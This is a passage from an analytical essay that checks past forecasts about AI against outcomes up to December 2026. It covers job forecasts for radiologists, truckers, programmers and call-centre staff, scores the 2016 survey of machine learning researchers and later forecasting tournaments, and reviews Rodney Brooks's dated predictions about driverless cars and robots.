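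Official forecasters expect radiology to keep growing. *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't* (2026), a CNN article, cites a government projection that radiology employment will rise by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports a projection of 25.7% more radiologists by 2055, even without extra training places. Neither projection has reached its end date, and one based mainly on training places could miss a fall in demand.

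### Why AI did not replace them

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa reports that researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing other work. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read. Hinton said in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that his idea of the profession came from such a radiologist, a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans.

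These other duties would not by themselves have protected every job. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could do the same work with 64% of their radiologists. Scans would have to increase by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) to keep everyone busy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. On these rough figures, AI that did all the reading would still have removed about a fifth of the jobs (0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80). Herpfer expects doctors to fill the spare time with other tasks, but somebody would have to pay for those. Radiologists kept their jobs largely because AI had taken over little of the reading.

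So far, AI has saved radiologists a limited amount of time. One company's founder says its software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift. A Mayo Clinic tool that measures kidneys saves 15 to 30 minutes per examination. But Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check everything it flags.

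Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa found no layoffs, and Americans' use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton now gives this effect as the first reason he was wrong. It probably explains only part of the recent growth, since an ageing population and wider insurance cover would have increased the number of scans even without AI.

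Payment and liability rules protect radiologists too. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Software that works without a doctor must pass a harder regulatory test, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it because one fault could harm many patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that AI is not ready to do so at scale. The rules can't explain why Hinton's five-year forecast failed, since no product in 2021 could read the full range of scans, but they will matter more as the software improves.

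In 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair reading of his forecast, but it doesn't justify his advice, which made sense only if radiologists would soon have little left to do. By June 2026 he was calling the forecast "a bad prediction" and admitting he had been "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

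Radiologists have a licence that the law and insurers require, a shortage of trained competitors and patients who keep needing more scans. Few other workers have all three, so Gans is too reassuring in arguing that people can be more confident about other jobs if radiology, the one most at risk, has survived.

### Truck drivers

Truck driving looked easier to automate because drivers spend most of the day on one task. In September 2016, the Los Angeles Times warned in a headline that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade. A month later, a truck from Otto, a start-up owned by Uber, carried beer 120 miles along a Colorado highway with nobody in the driver's seat.

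Economists were more careful about dates. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the White House estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, but it did not say when. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2017 that drivers of all kinds could lose 300,000 jobs a year when the change was at its fastest. However, the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, warned in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) that up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million truck drivers in the US and Europe could be redundant by 2030 if driverless trucks spread quickly.

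The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose instead, from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trucking companies did cut jobs after 2022, but this was because demand for freight was weak and some companies failed, including Yellow, which had about 30,000 employees.

Driverless trucks came too late to affect these figures. Uber gave up on them in 2018, and Waymo put its truck programme on hold in 2023. Aurora, which bought Uber's driverless division, had planned to start commercial driverless freight by the end of 2023 but did not start until April 2025, between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Kodiak runs driverless trucks that carry sand to oil wells in West Texas.

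In early 2026 Aurora extended its service to a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The trip takes around 15 hours, and federal rules let one person drive only 11 hours in a shift, so the business case for driverless trucks is good. Aurora aimed to have hundreds of them by the end of the year. But even 500 trucks, each doing the work of two drivers, would replace only 1,000 people, or one American trucker in 2,000.

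Some researchers questioned the forecasts of mass unemployment while they were still popular. *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018) estimated that about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs were at risk, and *Truck-Driving Jobs* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2020) estimated 300,000 to 400,000. The larger figures had included local drivers, who deal with narrow streets, loading docks and customers, while the first driverless trucks were suited to long stretches of highway. If these lower estimates are right, driverless trucks could do all the long-distance highway driving and still leave about four in five truckers with work.

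### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation". Their estimate is the most quoted number in this debate.

Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations and asked machine learning researchers whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. Then they took official ratings of how much each occupation requires nine things that were hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model relating these ratings to the researchers' answers and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70%, which they called high risk, employed 47% of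 American workers.

Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might be able to do within "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take over, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. People who quoted the figure to say that 47% of jobs would disappear by the 2030s mistook a guess about technology for a forecast of job losses. Even the guess about technology can't be fully judged until about 2033.

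Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of automation and accountants 94%, but employment in both occupations has grown. They gave telemarketers 99%, and the number of telemarketers in the US has more than halved since 2013, though offshoring and call-blocking may explain much of the decline. They rated doctors as a single group and gave them less than 1%, so their estimates did not support what Hinton said about radiologists three years later.

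Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same tasks. They used a survey in which workers described what they did, and found that many people in high-risk occupations also spent time on tasks machines did badly, such as dealing with customers face to face. They estimated that about 9% of American jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. Most of that gap comes from looking at each worker's tasks instead of the typical tasks of their occupation.

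### Forrester and Gartner

In September 2016, Forrester forecast that AI would eliminate 6% of US jobs, or nearly 9 million, by 2021, starting with customer service representatives and later reaching truck and taxi drivers. US payrolls instead grew from about 145 million in September 2016 to about 149 million at the end of 2021, despite the pandemic. The number of customer service representatives stayed at around 2.7 or 2.8 million.

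Forrester's forecast was also less definite than the headlines. The Guardian quoted the report's prediction that "a disruptive tidal wave will begin" by 2021, which is a much weaker claim than that 6% of jobs would be gone by then. But people remembered the 6% figure, and job losses came nowhere near it.

Gartner made a bolder forecast in October 2014, when its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, told a conference that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. US payrolls rose from about 140 million that month to nearly 159 million at the end of 2025. This growth doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because the economy could have lost a third of its old jobs to machines and created even more new ones. But a loss of that size would have been obvious in the largest occupations, and no such loss appeared there.

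Gartner had changed its view well before then. In December 2017, it forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 while eliminating 1.8 million. It is hard to see how one method could have produced both of Gartner's forecasts. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its figure.

### Programmers

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first forecast was due by September 2025.

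Whether and when the forecast came true depends on whose code is counted. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code on many teams at Anthropic. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure for September 2026 from the company's securities filing. By that date, the forecast took 18 months to come true instead of six, a ratio of 3. The true ratio for Anthropic is probably lower, because the company may have passed 90% well before then.

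Elsewhere, AI wrote a much smaller share of code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that at the end of 2024 AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If Amodei meant all the world's code, his forecast was too early, and nobody can reliably say by how much.

Amodei's forecast was still much better than most of those about cars or robots. For a leading company, it was wrong by months, and AI did take over the task. But AI's share of code is a poor measure of displacement. If a team's programmers write as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI writes 90% of the code and nobody has lost any work. Amodei said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do.

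### Customer service

Hinton told Big Technology that call-centre workers are more exposed than radiologists, because cheaper service will not make people complain about their bills much more often. He expects AI to replace all call-centre workers, but gave no date. The interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests were letting staff spend longer on difficult calls.

Some companies cut staff and then changed their minds. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the cuts and apologised the next month, after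 the workers' union reported that call volumes were rising.

Other companies have kept the savings. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said the software company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing more of the work. Salesforce moved some of those employees to other jobs. Klarna kept its assistant, so its reversal was evidence that it had cut too far, not that the software was useless.

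In contrast to its 2014 forecast, Gartner predicted in March 2025 that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to reduce their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. Even if that happens, the other half could still cut many jobs.

### Employment studies since ChatGPT

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The forecast runs until 2030. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. In December 2025, Hinton predicted that AI would gain the ability to replace many other jobs in 2026 (Ma, 2025). His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could be right even if employers replace hardly anyone by the end of that year.

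The most worrying evidence is a fall in employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. Among software developers of that age, employment was almost 20% below its peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The 13% estimate allows for shocks that hit whole companies, so a bad year at technology firms can't easily explain it.

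*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found a similar pattern in the careers of 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. Firms that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff relative to firms that did not, mainly by hiring fewer people. News about layoffs may miss this decline, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without announcing a cut.

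Studies of larger groups found little or no effect from AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US was not changing much faster than it had during earlier technological shifts. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, but they found tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed.

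These findings can all be true. If young people in exposed occupations were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.3%, which is easy to miss in national figures. Denmark's results may also differ because it has different employers and labour laws. Whether AI caused the fall is harder to establish. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and advertisements for software jobs were declining months before ChatGPT came out that November. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes, and their result held when they left out technology firms. AI probably explains some of the decline, but how much is uncertain.

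Even if AI caused the whole decline, it was slower than Amodei's forecast requires. At the same rate, a 13% decline in about two years and eight months would reach roughly a third by May 2030, and only in the most exposed occupations. But the models of 2026 are far more capable than those the 2025 studies covered, so the decline could speed up a great deal before then.

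## What do surveys and tournaments show when every forecast is counted?

Many of the forecasts about cars, robots and professions became famous because they failed. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give a fairer sample because the organisers fix the questions in advance, and a scorer can later count every answer, including the unremarkable ones.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

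*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied, mostly academics. People with strong views may be more likely to answer a survey, so the team compared respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

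The researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from sorting lists to writing a bestseller. Each researcher saw only four, chosen at random, so the typical task had fewer than 40 answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording, which is often demanding. A laundry robot has to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. A LEGO robot has to assemble any set from its instructions, without specialised hardware, and a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. Because the survey asked what a top laboratory could do within a year, a task can count as feasible even if nobody has done it.

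Half the respondents named the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats are equivalent, but the answers differed greatly. For laundry, the median respondent who named years gave a 90% chance within ten years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 55%. For telephone banking, the figures were 90% and 40%. Claims about what experts expected in 2016 should therefore specify which group's answers they use.

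### Levermore's score of 0.21

Levermore scored the forecasts of the researchers who had named years for when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They had expected AI to do about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and Levermore judged that it had done ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) now gives a score of 0.21, though an older copy still gives 0.19. Two days after publication, Levermore changed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players from video of the screen but could explain its own moves in games. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because Levermore's method gave that task a 50% chance, and the squared gap between forecast and outcome is then 0.25 either way. The method gave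 explaining moves only a 10% chance, so that task's squared gap rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

Stretching or shrinking every predicted wait made the score worse.

| Change to every predicted wait | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 (the article gives both) |

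This is decent evidence that the researchers had no strong lean in either direction up to 2023. It is much weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random once and got a worse score, 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A person who gave every task a 31% chance would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21.

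Sorting the tasks by their median dates for a 50% chance shows the same weakness. Eight of those dates had passed by Levermore's cut-off. AI had done four of the eight tasks (grouping images of unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions and winning at poker) but not the other four (StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry). It had also done six of the 24 tasks with later dates. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 32 tasks, at least four would have landed in the group of eight about 19% of the time.

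The six tasks that AI achieved early were answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, explaining moves in games and filming a scene from a new angle. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and code and slower in games and robotics. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers' median answers still gave future dates for some tasks that, in Levermore's view, AI could already do.

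### The count in December 2026

By the ten-year mark in mid-2026, the median dates of 20 more tasks had passed, leaving only four still ahead. The table shows the status of the 22 tasks that Levermore marked as not done. "Doubtful" means AI can do something close to the task, but whether it meets the exact standard is untested or debatable. "Not shown" means no public result comes close enough.

| Task | 50% date | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
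|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2023 | Language models do this for widely spoken languages | Met |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US high-school history exam in March 2023 | Met |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing in April 2026 | Met |
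| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, and the best human 90 | Met |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | Robots fold unfamiliar clothes, but perhaps not at a shop employee's speed | Doubtful |
| Do telephone banking | 2022 | Voice agents handle many calls, with mixed results for customers | Doubtful |
| Recognise an object from one picture | 2024 | General models often can, but a full comparison with people is lacking | Doubtful |
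| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | OpenAI's Whisper learned from web audio with transcripts, a similar method | Doubtful |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | Good enough for most listeners, but the task specifies an expert | Doubtful |
| Play any new computer game after ten minutes | 2026 | Models manage some games | Doubtful |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat human scores on the 57 standard games in 2020, but hundreds exist | Doubtful |
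| Compose a US top 40 song | 2026 | An AI-made song led a country download chart in 2025, on few sales | Doubtful |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 2026 | Convincing to many listeners, but the task specifies experienced ones | Doubtful |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | AI agents can run experiments and fit equations | Doubtful |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one document | 2036 | Gemini learned a rare language from a grammar book, a much richer source | Doubtful |
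| Write a bestseller | 2046 | AI can write a whole novel, but its quality is a matter of taste | Doubtful |
| Routinely find and prove theorems for top journals | 2066 | AI has proved famous open problems, but people usually choose them | Doubtful |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | Few laboratories have tried | Not shown |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II from the screen | 2021 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but read game data directly | Not shown |
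| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | The best known systems practised for about two hours | Not shown |
| Beat the best at Go after only as many games as they have played | 2024 | AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | Robots have copied small brick structures | Not shown |

Adding Levermore's ten successes gives a new four-way count.

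| | February 2023 | December 2026, clear cases | December 2026, doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date passed, met | 4 | 13 | 10 (met or not met) |
| Median date passed, not met | 4 | 5 | |
| Median date ahead, met | 6 | 1 | 3 (met or not met) |
| Median date ahead, not met | 18 | 0 | |

AI has done between 14 and 27 of the 32 tasks. The people who named years had expected about 18 by now, and those who gave probabilities about 13 (the sum of their ten-year medians). Most of the doubtful cases that depend on sound, images or equations would probably pass a fair test, which would bring the total to 20 or more. If so, both groups were somewhat too cautious overall.

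### Laundry, LEGO and the 5 km race

The survey's forecasts for three robot tasks turned out very differently. The forecast for the 5-kilometre race was nearly exact. The winning robot in Beijing, built by the phone maker Honor, finished the half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, well under the human road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. The actual wait was nearly ten years, against a median forecast of ten, so the wait ratio is 0.98. Grace and colleagues combined the answers from both halves of the survey, which gives a predicted wait of 11.8 years and means the robot was early.

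Laundry folding took longer than forecast. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots folded clothes for two hours in an unfamiliar home. If that is good enough, the wait was about 9.4 years instead of the forecast 5.5, or 1.7 times as long. But the company's results do not show that a robot can keep pace with a shop employee. If the speed requirement is still unmet, the wait is at least 1.9 times as long as forecast and still growing.

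No laboratory has shown a robot that can build whatever LEGO set it is given. That forecast is only about six months overdue, so it is too early to tell much about the size of the error. Building LEGO requires grip, which running a race does not, and Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* gives some reason to expect a longer delay. It found that robots that move from place to place are in commercial use, delivering food and carrying goods in warehouses, while most industrial and household tasks are not at that stage.

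### The most confident forecasts did worst

The people who named years had given nine of the tasks at least a 90% chance by mid-2026, so at least eight should have succeeded. Four clearly have, three have not (StarCraft, Angry Birds and fast learning of Atari games) and two are doubtful (laundry and telephone banking). Counting both doubtful cases as successes brings the total to six. If the probabilities were right and the tasks independent, a total of six or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time.

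Among the goals AI reached sooner than forecast, the largest error was in mathematics. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 35 years, and it took about nine and a half, or 0.27 of the forecast time. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of success within ten years at 5%.

These errors cancel out in a count of tasks but add up in a Brier score. Levermore's method, applied to the verdicts above, gives a ten-year score between 0.25 and 0.38, depending on the doubtful cases. The probabilities from the other half of the survey give a score between 0.25 and 0.42. Over ten years, the researchers did no better than someone who answered 50% to everything, which would score 0.25.

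A good objection is that the three failures among the most confident forecasts are all games, and laboratories largely stopped working on games once language models took off. DeepMind did not return to StarCraft with a system that met the survey's conditions. The survey asked only what a top laboratory *could* do, and with the methods of 2026 one might well manage all three. Counting them as feasible would improve the score of the people who named years to between 0.18 and 0.30. Levermore also counted only public results, and acknowledged that this was probably conservative. Some of the survey's forecasts may therefore look too early because laboratories lost interest in the tasks.

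### Later tournaments on benchmarks and mathematics

Since 2016, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The clearest case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four of these questions.

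| Test | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about a 25% chance and the superforecasters about 10%. The four questions are not independent tests, because the same advance in language models drove all the outcomes, but the superforecasters' errors are still large. They had been good at predicting elections and wars, where it is often wise to assume that little will change, and that habit may have made their forecasts worse here.

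The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Forecasts about different aspects of AI showed a similar split in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither consistently too high nor consistently too low. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies,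 were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

The overestimates deserve less weight than they seem to. As Prieto points out, some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. Neither is a good measure of AI progress. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it agrees with the 2022 tournament.

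By the end of 2024, forecasters had largely caught up with AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected answers from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Dividing the actual gain by the forecast gain in Epoch AI's published scores shows the size of the error. A ratio above 1 means that forecasters expected too small a gain.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
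|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
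| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially given how fast scores were rising. But the respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their success does not show that most AI researchers had adjusted their forecasts. Short-range accuracy on benchmarks also gives little reason to prefer 2030 to a later date, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that accurate benchmark forecasts put the world on course for 2030 only if taken naively.

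A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly was again too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar award. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI's agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, less than a year after the paper came out.

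The panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one model, so most of the expected gain had arrived in under three weeks.

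### Revenue, risk and public attention

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world have missed in both directions. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the true figure. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting value, since by December 2024 the companies were already earning at an annual rate of about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew nearly fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that even someone who started from the right figure and assumed that revenue would triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

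The same people expected far too much public alarm. They thought the share of Americans who called computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem would more than quadruple, but it hardly moved. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

Forecasts of risk were too low. Respondents were asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those probabilities imply about 1.6 increases on average, but all three happened. Three cases are too few to prove a bias, but the weapons forecast was a clear miss. Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that AI could give much useful help to people without expert training.

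On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one participant reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the reverse of the common complaint that AI enthusiasts expect too much of the technology's effects.

People who publish their own scores tend to do only modestly well. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22. Brundage's forecasts were best where he could extend a numerical trend and worse after he talked with a few bullish experts. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts for the years since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This hit rate is hard to compare with others because the report's authors chose which events to forecast and could have picked easier or harder ones.

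In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts helped a great deal, but even the group medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. Extending the trend of the past few years is therefore a sensible starting point for predicting next year's benchmark score.

### Robots, driverless cars and use at work

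The tournaments are a poor test of the failures described earlier, because nearly all their scored AI questions concern software, money or opinion. The 2016 survey did include truck driving, one of several occupations that respondents considered separately from the 32 tasks. Both halves of the sample gave it a 50% chance of being automatable within ten years, one of the few points on which they agreed. The ten years ended in mid-2026. Driverless trucks were by then carrying freight on some highways, but no machine could do the whole job, which includes city streets and loading docks. The forecast was therefore too early, though nobody can yet say by how much.

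McKinsey's *Where to next?*, its third survey of leaders in the driverless car industry, found that they expected adoption to take longer than they had before, even as American services passed 450,000 paid rides a week. They were also concerned about rising development costs. The later dates suggest that the leaders thought their earlier forecasts had been too early, but revising a forecast is not the same as checking it against what happened.

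Most of the recent forecasts on this subject cannot be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert on the institute's panel expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027. The superforecaster expects 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, so the share would roughly double every year. At that rate, it would reach the panel's 7.3% less than two years later than the panel expects. In August, FutureSearch judged in its *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) that Waymo's target of a million rides a week was slipping, which favours the lower forecast.

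For robots, the only clearly scored forecast outside the 2016 survey was too cautious, though it was about investment. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. The report was largely right that companies would struggle to find customers, as Agility's accounts and Tesla's idle robots show, but investors kept funding them.

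AI use at work will be a better test in 2030. The median expert on the panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by then, about four times the share when the panel answered. Use would have to double about every two and a half years to reach that level, much slower growth than the same experts have seen in AI's test scores.

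## Did the sceptics of the 2010s forecast better?

Rodney Brooks wrote his own questions and judged his own answers, unlike the forecasters in a tournament. On 1 January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions*, a list of forecasts about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In August 2026 he judged all the remaining dates before 2030, some more than a year early, which left 19 forecasts open.

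### Three kinds of date

In Brooks's forecasts, "no earlier than 2028" means something will not happen before 2028, and "by 2028" means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when Brooks will be 95. Some forecasts combine the first two forms to give a window. For example, he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

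Brooks chose the dates by asking how far each technology had got. He judged it a long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes existed. If companies had already deployed versions at scale, he thought it might come fairly soon. He also considered how quickly people replace their equipment and how much they need the new technology.

The table gives seven of the "no earlier than" forecasts. The outcomes that mention Waymo count only if a taxi that can get advice from remote staff still qualifies as driverless.

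| Forecast | Not before | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | No such lane |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with marked stops | 2022 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten during 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
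| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of stops | 2032 | Waymo had something close to it in San Francisco by January 2025 |

The ten-city forecast is the most impressive, because the event followed within two years of the date Brooks gave. He had also expected people to drive the same cars at other times, which hasn't happened. The 50-city forecast is almost certainly right as well. For it to be wrong, Waymo would have to add 35 cities in the 14 months to the end of 2027, and it added only about nine in most of 2026.

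The forecast about elderly people covers tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that nobody had a robot that could do even one of these repeatedly. It is hard to see how a company could sell one that does several by the end of 2027.

### Why any delay counts as a success

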